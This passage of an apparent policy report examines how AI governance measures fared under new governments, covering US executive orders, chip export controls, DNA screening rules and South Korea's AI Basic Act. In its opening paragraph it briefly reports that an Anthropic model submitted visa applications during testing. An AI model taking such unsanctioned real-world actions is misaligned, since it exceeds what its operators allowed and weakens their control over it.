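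Trump called the pact "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. In October he created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the FTC is one of its vice chairs. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force then told developers to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

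The pact originally had no deadlines, but in early December the six companies agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each must form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

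These deadlines make the pact easier to monitor, because outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But meeting them is weak evidence of safer behaviour, since the companies choose their own auditors and can meet every December deadline before any audit has taken place. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), the Cato Institute welcomed the pact as a step towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the pact "a start".

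### Two explanations for the return

One explanation is that AI had become so capable that any government would have wanted to examine it before release. The timing supports this, since Trump showed little interest in a formal system of review for fifteen months after revoking Biden's order, then signed an order setting one up within two months of the Mythos preview. The contents of Trump's order also fit, because it deals almost entirely with what Mythos was known to be good at. Biden's officials had worried about a wider range of dangers, some of them still hypothetical in 2023.

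The other explanation is that the institute had survived with its testers and company contacts, which the new administration could use. The institute announced its May agreements before Trump settled on an order, and if the framework does mirror evaluations already under way, the institute's work also shaped the framework's design.

The first explanation better accounts for the decision to act. The institute was available throughout 2025, but Trump did not order a wider system of review that year. When officials did want one, they did not put the institute in charge. The May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, and the final order includes the Commerce Department only as an adviser, through NIST, without mentioning the institute. Later that month, officials also told the institute to pause its public reports, as Gizmodo noted.

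The institute's survival probably affected how quickly review began and what form it took more than whether it happened at all. Some developers already knew how to give government testers access to an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. Without the institute, the NSA might still have reviewed Mythos, but officials would have had to negotiate with each company from scratch during an emergency. Nobody can test this directly, because there is only one case to study.

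### What the gap cost

It is difficult to show that the period without a federal order caused any particular harm. The clearest loss is information, because the June order did not restore developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department, and that duty was still missing in December 2026. Testing suffered less because the institute carried on, though it announced fewer agreements until May 2026.

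If the 2023 duty had still been in force, and Mythos had been above its computing threshold, Anthropic would have had to report its training plans and the results of tests for hacking ability. Officials might then have had months to prepare. But Anthropic was already working with the institute and may have told it much the same things. A confidential report to Commerce also would not have fixed any software, and Biden's order created nothing quite like the Treasury's clearinghouse.

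The government had to improvise. It restricted Anthropic's models seven weeks before its framework was ready, and delayed GPT-5.6 under a procedure it had not published. A standing system might have made those decisions more predictable, but it might not have, because neither Biden's reporting duty nor Trump's order sets a standard for when a model is too dangerous to release.

### Why a successor could undo it as easily

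Order 14409 has the same legal form as Order 14110, so a future president can revoke it in a day. Trump included the standard provision that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so companies and the public would have little basis for suing to keep it. Developers can stop taking part at any time, and officials can rewrite the framework without asking for public comment.

Some of what the order created may last longer. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The NSA could keep its benchmarks and trained evaluators if the order disappeared, and the power to impose export controls would also remain. Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a statute that lets a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

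A successor who wanted to avoid a public argument would not need to revoke the order, because the NSA's director could raise the threshold until no model met it. The threshold is classified, so people outside the process might not find out.

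## Does presenting a measure as national security make it last?

When pre-release review returned in 2026, Trump's officials justified it mainly by citing the threat of cyberattack. Some advocates of AI governance think presenting a measure as national security helps it last, because a new president can easily cancel something that looks like the other party's social policy but will look weak for cancelling a defence against hackers, biological weapons or China. They therefore expect such a measure to keep support from both parties.

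Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security makes a version of this argument about synthetic DNA in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). Hopkins attributes the political momentum behind screening DNA orders to rare bipartisan agreement on security, along with industry support and biosecurity incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) took a similar approach with the new administration. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), written for the White House science office, ARI praised a Trump order as a step towards "comprehensive biosecurity governance" and called for Congress to codify the screening requirements.

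Critics distrust how governments use the security label. Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials were justifying model tests more by immediate security risks than by ethics or existential danger. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that the tests could be "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield".

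### Chip export controls

Controls on chip exports are the longest-running case. In October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and it later tightened the limits. Morrison Foerster's 2025 client alert *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reported that the older controls on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries remained under the new administration, even though it was dropping a newer chip rule.

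That newer rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, had the same justification and failed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries, and a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In the rule's summary, BIS said it had determined that these controls were necessary for national security and foreign policy. But chip companies such as Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and allied governments had also protested.

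On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The rule remained law, however. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditor, found that a year later Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed for repeal. It also concluded that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The bureau repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after Commerce had announced that it would not be enforced.

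The administration kept the security argument when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule. On the day it announced the rescission, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access also restored older licence requirements and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. As Morrison Foerster noted, the bureau kept one part of the Diffusion Rule, the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

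Decisions about particular chips changed much faster. In April 2025 the administration began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to fit within Biden's limits. In July it promised to grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Later that year, after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

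AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that in January 2026 officials began considering H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions and a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States, and that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said the head of the export bureau pressed staff to approve sales faster. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of licences for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, but the records do not confirm that any chips were delivered.

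Beijing then restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The American licensing system kept its name and function throughout, but its effect depended on what Trump wanted from Xi and, by the autumn, on how many chips Xi would let in.

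Security framing may add to this instability, because a control aimed at a rival becomes something to trade when relations improve. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) also describes pressure from Congress for tighter controls. The House had passed a Republican's bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators had proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China.

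### Investment in Chinese technology

The best case for the strategy is a programme that restricts American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI. Biden ordered it in 2023 through Executive Order 14105, and the Treasury's rules took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before he left office. Trump ordered a review of the programme but did not cancel it. On 18 December 2025 he signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gave the programme a statutory basis.

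Pillsbury's *FY2026 NDAA statutory framework outbound investment restrictions* describes the Act as largely building on Biden's programme, though it is not an exact copy. The Treasury must issue further regulations by March 2027, which could widen some parts of the programme and narrow others, according to Hogan Lovells' *New outbound investment legislation in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) presents the Act as evidence that both parties worry about American money going to rival countries.

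The programme also had practical advantages. Congress passed the Act as part of the annual defence authorisation bill, which it has passed every year for more than six decades, so supporters did not have to find time and votes for a separate bill. Congress also authorised $150 million a year for the programme for the next two fiscal years. By comparison, the committee reviewing foreign investment in the United States had an operating budget of about $45 million in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), and the AI Safety Institute gets $10 million a year.

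### The National Security Memorandum

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25) was easier to undo. Order 14110 had called for the memorandum, which guided the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) on 24 October 2024. In *The National Security Memo on AI*, Shaw (2025) warned that Trump could rescind it on his first day.

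Trump left Biden's memorandum in place for sixteen months, then replaced it and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The government still had a national security policy on AI, but its aims had changed. Biden's memorandum opened with a commitment to protect human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. Trump's requires AI to be reliable and controllable and to respect civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens, but does not mention human rights or civil rights. It puts much more weight on speed, directing agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay".

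Trump also dropped the commerce secretary, whose department houses the AI Safety Institute, from the list of officials Biden had addressed. NIST had presented the TRAINS taskforce as a way to carry out Biden's memorandum, and the taskforce was still growing in May 2026, a month before Trump replaced the memorandum. The taskforce can continue under the institute's own powers. But Trump assigned the writing of standard test methods for national security AI to the Pentagon, working through the NSA's director, and to the director of national intelligence.

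Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the new memorandum and the June order on frontier models as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". But Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

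Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence, or make it themselves with a benchtop machine. Screening means checking the sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checking who the customer is. Federal guidance on screening, first issued in 2010, was voluntary. Biden's Order 14110 made screening a condition of research funding, on the grounds that AI could help people misuse biology. The White House OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) set out the details that April.

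The framework had about as strong a security case as an AI measure could have, but it did not survive intact. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that his order revoked the funding requirements and left the future of screening uncertain. In a notice on its website, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department promised an update once a new framework was available.

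The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after Trump's own deadline. It is stricter than the original, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains:

- Researchers with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years.
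- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Institutions that break the rules can immediately lose federal funding and become ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Biosecurity experts welcomed it but saw gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that an attacker could order fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides from several companies and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy does not cover many benchtop machines already in use. The policy also gives NIST a lot of work without enough money to do it.

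Privately funded laboratories are outside the policy too, and a later president can revise it. Bills in both houses would extend screening to the whole market. Major American DNA suppliers support such legislation and have a commercial reason to, since responsible companies now compete with others that skip the checks. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also shows support from scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. NTI hopes Congress will pass a combined bill early in its next term, which begins in January 2027.

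### Britain's change of name

In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He gave it a team to work on criminal misuse of AI, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Supporters of security framing can point out that the institute is still operating and has far more money than its American counterpart.

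But the new name cannot explain why Labour kept the institute in 2024. Kyle changed the name seven months after Labour took power, so the institute had already survived a change of governing party with "safety" in its title. The only change of government since then came in July 2026, when one Labour prime minister replaced another. The new name may still have helped the institute work with Trump's officials, who disliked the word "safety".

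### Separating framing from its advantages

Even if many security measures survived, that would not show that the national security framing had saved them. These measures often rest on firm statutes, such as the 2018 export control law that Trump signed in his first term. Established departments with budgets usually run them. Many also place little burden on AI developers, falling instead on investors, DNA suppliers or the government itself.

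Comparing survival rates alone can make security framing seem to protect measures when the difference comes from their legal form. As an invented example, suppose a new government inherits 20 security measures, 16 based on statutes and four on executive orders, and 20 civil-rights measures, four based on statutes and 16 on orders. If three-quarters of the statutes and one-quarter of the orders survive in each group, 13 security measures survive but only seven civil-rights measures do.

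The real cases vary in all these respects.

| Measure | Main justification | Legal basis | Who bore most of the burden | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022 | Security | Rules under a 2018 statute | Chip companies | Kept and widened, but with approved sales to China |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Security | Rule under the same statute | Chip companies, foreign buyers | Never enforced, mostly repealed |
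| Investment restrictions | Security | Rules under emergency powers | Investors | Written into statute |
| NSM-25 | Security | Presidential memorandum | Federal agencies | Replaced in June 2026, after nineteen months |
| DNA screening | Security | Funding condition | DNA suppliers, researchers | Replaced with a stricter version |
| Developers' reports under Order 14110 | Security | Executive order using the Defense Production Act | AI developers | Ended on Trump's first day |
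| Rules on federal AI use (M-24-10) | Rights and safety | White House memorandum | Federal agencies | Replaced, most safeguards kept |
| National AI Research Resource | Research access | Pilot programme | Almost nobody | Kept |

The Diffusion Rule and the investment restrictions both took effect in January 2025, and both were about keeping American technology or money from China. Commerce stopped the Diffusion Rule within four months, while Congress codified the investment restrictions within a year. Their framing was much the same, so something else must explain the difference, most likely opposition to the Diffusion Rule from chip companies and allied governments.

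NSM-25 was framed around national security and M-24-10 around rights and safety, but the two are otherwise fairly similar. Both were memoranda that Order 14110 had called for, and both governed the government's own use of AI, so neither placed much burden on AI developers. NSM-25 lasted fourteen months longer under Trump, which is some evidence that a national security framing helps a measure last. But OMB kept most of M-24-10's safeguards in its replacement, M-25-21, and Trump later told officials writing the new rules for national security systems to stay as close to M-25-21 as was appropriate.

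A better test would compare many measures with the same legal form, similar funding and similar costs to companies, but different justifications. There are probably too few AI measures for this yet. Researchers could also show legislators' staff the same measure with either a security or a consumer-protection argument, chosen at random, and ask whether they would support repealing it. This would isolate the effect of framing on stated support, although staff might act differently under pressure from lobbyists or a president. It would also avoid a problem with the historical record, where politicians may have chosen the security label for measures that were already popular.

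### The price

The most predictable drawback of presenting a measure as national security is a narrower scope. Bias, labour and privacy are difficult to present as threats from hackers or foreign rivals, so officials who accept only security arguments have little reason to keep working on them. The American institute lost its tasks on discrimination and privacy in this way. Civil liberties may have little force even when they remain in a text. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to them.

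Security work is also easier to hide. Trump's June 2026 memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, and the benchmarks under his order on frontier models are also classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check a secret test, and a government can quietly stop running it. The British institute still publishes, so security framing does not require this much secrecy.

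Decisions also tend to move to different agencies. The NSA sets the threshold for review under the June order. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November 2026 chip rule, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. These offices may have better intelligence or more influence, but they have less experience consulting the public about how AI affects workers or consumers.

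A measure's purpose may change the most. If rivalry with China justifies a measure, officials can reasonably ask whether it helps the United States compete, and a safeguard that slows American developers will often fail that test. In the June memorandum, Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries. He also told agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy.

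Officials have used a security power against a company that tried to limit how the government uses its models. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

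### Is a narrow measure better than none?

Supporters can reply that a narrow measure that still operates is better than a broad one that a later government revokes. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, some of them still unreleased, according to Goldman. It might have closed if it had insisted on keeping its whole 2023 mission. The new DNA policy is also stricter than the one it replaced, so accepting a security rationale does not always mean accepting a weaker rule.

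This reply is convincing for the institute, whose survival was in doubt in early 2025. It is less convincing as general advice, because the choice is not always between a narrow measure and no measure. Most of the safeguards in M-24-10 survived without a security argument, and the developers' reports ended even though they had one. An advocate who gives up work on bias or privacy in advance may lose protections that a new government would have kept.

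Presenting a measure as national security probably helps keep its subject on the government's agenda, and the cases give this moderate support. Trump's administration kept returning to chips, DNA and dangerous model capabilities even after it had cancelled or suspended Biden's rules on them. The security framing did much less to protect particular rules. Researchers had no settled federal policy on DNA screening for eighteen months, and the terms for selling chips to China changed several times in two years.

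## How did South Korea's AI Basic Act survive an impeachment and a new president?

Most of the American measures were orders, memoranda or offices that a president controlled, but South Korea put much of its AI policy into one statute, the AI Basic Act. The National Assembly passed the Act twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and an acting president promulgated it. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, brought it into force on the planned date.

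| Date | Politics | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | | Assembly's science committee approves the bill |
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law; the Assembly votes it down within hours | |
| 14 December 2024 | Assembly impeaches Yoon | |
| 17 December 2024 | | Legislation and judiciary committee approves the bill |
| 26 December 2024 | | Full Assembly passes it |
| 27 December 2024 | Assembly impeaches the acting president, Han Duck-soo; Choi Sang-mok takes over | |
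| 21 January 2025 | | Choi's government promulgates it |
| 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court removes Yoon | |
| 3 June 2025 | Lee wins the election and takes office the next day | |
| 30 December 2025 | | Assembly amends it |
| 22 January 2026 | | Act, decree and first amendments in force |
| 21 July 2026 | | Remaining amendments in force |

The parties had settled the text before the crisis began. The science committee approved it unanimously a week before martial law, according to the Seoul law firm Yulchon. The full Assembly then passed it by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. Parties opposed to Yoon held 192 of the 300 seats, so at least 68 members of his People Power Party must have voted for it.

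Choi could still have vetoed the Act, and acting presidents did veto several other opposition-backed bills that winter. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, Andrews quotes Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer who saw no reason for a veto because every party supported the bill. A two-thirds majority of the Assembly members voting could also have overridden a veto. Choi's government promulgated the Act the day after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

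### What the Act does

Much of the Act is about helping the industry. The chapter on technology and industry now has 17 articles, on subjects such as training data, data centres, start-ups and skilled workers, according to the official English headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Six articles deal with companies' duties. The table shows the main duties and what the Assembly left for the government to decide later.

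| Subject | Duty in the Act | Left to the decree and guidelines | Can the ministry fine a first breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI and its output | Tell users in advance that a service runs on AI; label what it generates, with clear notice of realistic fakes | Methods and exceptions | Only for not telling users in advance |
| High-impact AI | Check before launch whether the system is high-impact; manage risks, explain the system, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | Further areas of use, criteria, details of each duty | No, apart from the same duty to tell users |
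| The most powerful models | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life; report the results to the science ministry | Computing threshold | No |
| Large foreign companies | Appoint a representative in South Korea | How large | Yes |

High-impact AI means systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's CSET, lists ten of these areas, including health care, nuclear safety, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree. AI used for national defence or security is exempt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

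The decree later set the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the figure Biden used in 2023. The safety duties apply only if a model also uses the most advanced technology and threatens grave harm to basic rights, according to a Korean news agency report, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (윤, 2026). *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that no model met the threshold when the ministry outlined the decree in September 2025.

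The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $21,000). The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists only three grounds for a fine: not telling users in advance that a service runs on AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. If a developer skips its safety work, the ministry must therefore first investigate and order the company to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys.

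Even then, the fine would hardly matter to a large company. One of the thresholds for having to appoint a representative is annual revenue of 1 trillion won, according to the International Trade Administration, the US export promotion agency. The maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that amount. An order to suspend a service could cost such a company far more.

### What changed under Lee

Lee took office seven and a half months before the Act's duties were due to begin, and the decree was still unwritten. His government could therefore settle many of the questions that mattered most to companies without asking the Assembly to amend the Act.

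On 8 September 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT took a draft of the Act's enforcement decree to Lee's new National AI Strategy Committee. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that the draft followed the principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and included a period of guidance before any fines. The ministry opened its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* to public comment from 12 November to 22 December.

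Some critics wanted the government to suspend the duties. The ministry refused and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised to enforce the duties flexibly, Yoo (2025) reported on 24 December in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. The following year, the European Union postponed its own duties for AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, according to 이 and 남 (2026) in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*. South Korean companies got no such delay, but faced less risk if they failed to comply.

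Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026) that the ministry also changed whom the Act protects. Park reads the original Act as requiring developers and businesses that deploy AI to protect the people it affects. Under the ministry's rules, suppliers mainly have to protect "users", who include businesses that deploy the AI.

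Suppose an employer buys AI software to screen job applicants. According to Park, the supplier now has to protect the employer, although the employer may largely control how the software is used. The applicants, who have the most to lose from a bad decision, are no longer the scheme's main focus. Park treats this confusion as a side effect of the ministry's effort to reduce duplicate rules and compliance costs. Lee's AI committee has since called for amendments to resolve the confusion.

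The amendments that the Assembly passed on 30 December 2025 instead merged nine bills and gave a legal basis to initiatives the government had already announced, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. The state can also help pay for AI services for people who struggle to use them. The decree extends this group to jobseekers and employees of small firms outside the capital region, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Other provisions support start-ups and new research institutes. The articles on duties and fines stayed in the Act.

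The Assembly also wrote the presidential AI committee's new name into the Act. Yoon's National AI Committee had become the National AI Strategy Committee, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* interprets the change as a move from oversight to economic growth. But South Korea's AI Safety Institute kept "safety" in its official English name, unlike its American and British counterparts.

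### The first year

The Act came into force on 22 January 2026 with a grace period that will last until at least 22 January 2027. During this period, the ministry generally defers fines and the investigations that would lead to them. The ministry has not committed to an end date, and the period will probably last several years, according to the IAPP article.

Officials can still investigate in exceptional cases. It is unclear whether they have done so, but the ministry has put its effort into guidance. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in the trade newspaper *Electronic Times*, reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact.

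The labeling rules confused many companies. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI output with an invisible watermark, but the company must also tell people at least once, in writing or speech, that AI made it. Companies complained that this made an invisible mark pointless. One lawyer told the newspaper that developers should do the watermarking, since they have the technical means and the businesses using their models often do not.

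Business groups kept asking for changes. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for large companies, requested 19, according to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. The federation complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI sold to customers. This may overstate the problem. Lee Kwang-wook, a lawyer, advises in 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company does not become subject to the Act merely because its staff use AI to summarise internal documents.

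Lee's government has given the Act a larger role. On 6 November, Ha Jung-woo, the vice-chair of the presidential committee, announced that all ministries would follow a common direction based on the Act when they write or amend their own AI laws (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). If they do, repealing the Act will be harder because other laws will depend on its definitions.

### Why nobody repealed it

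The Act probably survived partly because members of both main parties helped write it. By Shin & Kim's count, it merged 19 bills: five from Yoon's party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. Members of both main parties could therefore claim part of the Act as their own, and many still act as if they do. Lawmakers introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The article describes most of these bills, and none of the ones it describes would repeal the Act.

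Four lead sponsors of the new bills had also proposed bills that went into the original Act. Two of them, Ahn Cheol-soo and Kim Sung-won, belong to the party that lost the presidency. Ahn wants to divide the labelling duty between developers and the services that use their models. Kim wants to let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security, which would make the Act stricter.

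Combining promotion and regulation in one text probably also helped the Act survive, but less than it may seem. Lee wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and the Act gives his ministries a legal basis for spending on that goal. Even *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, described the industrial policy as in the right spirit, though it called the regulatory part dangerously inadequate. This explains why Lee would want to keep the Act but not why he kept the regulatory duties, because the Assembly could amend one part without touching the other, as it did in December 2025.

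The Act took effect after a year's delay, so no company had to comply with it before Lee took office, and few had a concrete grievance. But the delay also gave opponents time to organise. South Korean companies had a year to lobby for a postponement, and the ministry still refused, whereas American chip companies had only four months to fight the AI Diffusion Rule before Trump's officials abandoned it.

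The details left to the decree may explain more of the Act's survival. A government that disliked parts of the Act could soften them by writing narrow rules, so it had less need to ask the Assembly for a repeal. Park's account directly supports this, as it describes a ministry changing how the law worked without amending it. The grace period worked in much the same way.

The ministry's own interests also help explain why the Act survived. Park argues that the ministry supported the legislation partly to extend its authority into AI, and that it cared more about passing a law quickly than about the law's quality. Its minister under Yoon, Yoo Sang-im, called the Act "a crucial milestone". The same ministry then wrote the decree under Lee, and a repeal would have taken away powers it had only just gained.

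### A friendly successor

The change of president was a fairly easy test for South Korea's AI Basic Act, because Lee's Democratic Party already controlled the Assembly that passed it, and Lee led the party at the time. Similarly, if a Democratic Congress passed an AI law under a Republican president and a Democrat then won the White House, it wouldn't be very surprising if the law survived.

Lee's government was committed to rapid AI growth, and his party had the votes to delete the Act's duties or delay them for years. Industry would have welcomed either, but the party kept the duties and made the penalties less threatening.

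The Act would face a harder test under a People Power Party president with a majority in the Assembly. That could not normally happen before 2030, when Lee's five-year term ends, though the party could win the Assembly in 2028. Judging by the December 2024 vote and the 2026 bills, such a president might not want to repeal the Act either. But the party's lawmakers have only dealt with a version that has yet to cost companies much, and they might feel differently if the ministry suspended a popular service.

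### Is it a law in name only?

The IAPP article argues that the government neutralised the Act by postponing its consequences and reducing its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Companies that expect no investigation and a small fine have little financial reason to comply. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business praised the approach as a reference for other countries, which suggests that the company doesn't expect the rules to cost it much.

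The Act has still kept more of its function than this suggests. Its duties are legally binding, and there are sanctions for breaking them, although the ministry is not yet using them. The ministry also answers companies' questions, can confirm whether a system is high-impact and writes guidelines on how to comply. By contrast, the national AI ethics principles that the government published in August 2026 have no legal force. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, that "there are no sanctions for not following them".

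There is also some evidence that the Act has had an effect. Hundreds of companies have asked how to label their output, which would be unlikely if they all planned to ignore the rules. The federation has requested 19 changes to the Act, and it would have little reason to do so for a law it didn't expect to be enforced. But these questions and requests show only that companies are paying attention. To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need to know how many services labelled their output before and after January 2026, and whether banks or employers changed how they check high-impact systems. Even then, some companies might have made the same changes for European customers.

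The safety duties for powerful models are the most likely to have no practical effect, since a model must meet all three conditions before they apply. They were written mainly for future models, so a slow start was predictable. If the ministry never found that any model qualified, even as developers trained far larger ones, that would be much stronger evidence that the duties don't work in practice.

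The grace period could also last longer than a year. The ministry is revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact and aims to finish in January 2027, or within the first half of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the revision is late, officials will have to either investigate companies under criteria they are about to replace or put off enforcement again. A short extension to finish the guidelines would be reasonable, but repeated extensions without new guidelines would suggest that the government does not intend to enforce the duties at all.

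## What happened to AI measures under new governments in Britain, Canada and the United States in 2021?

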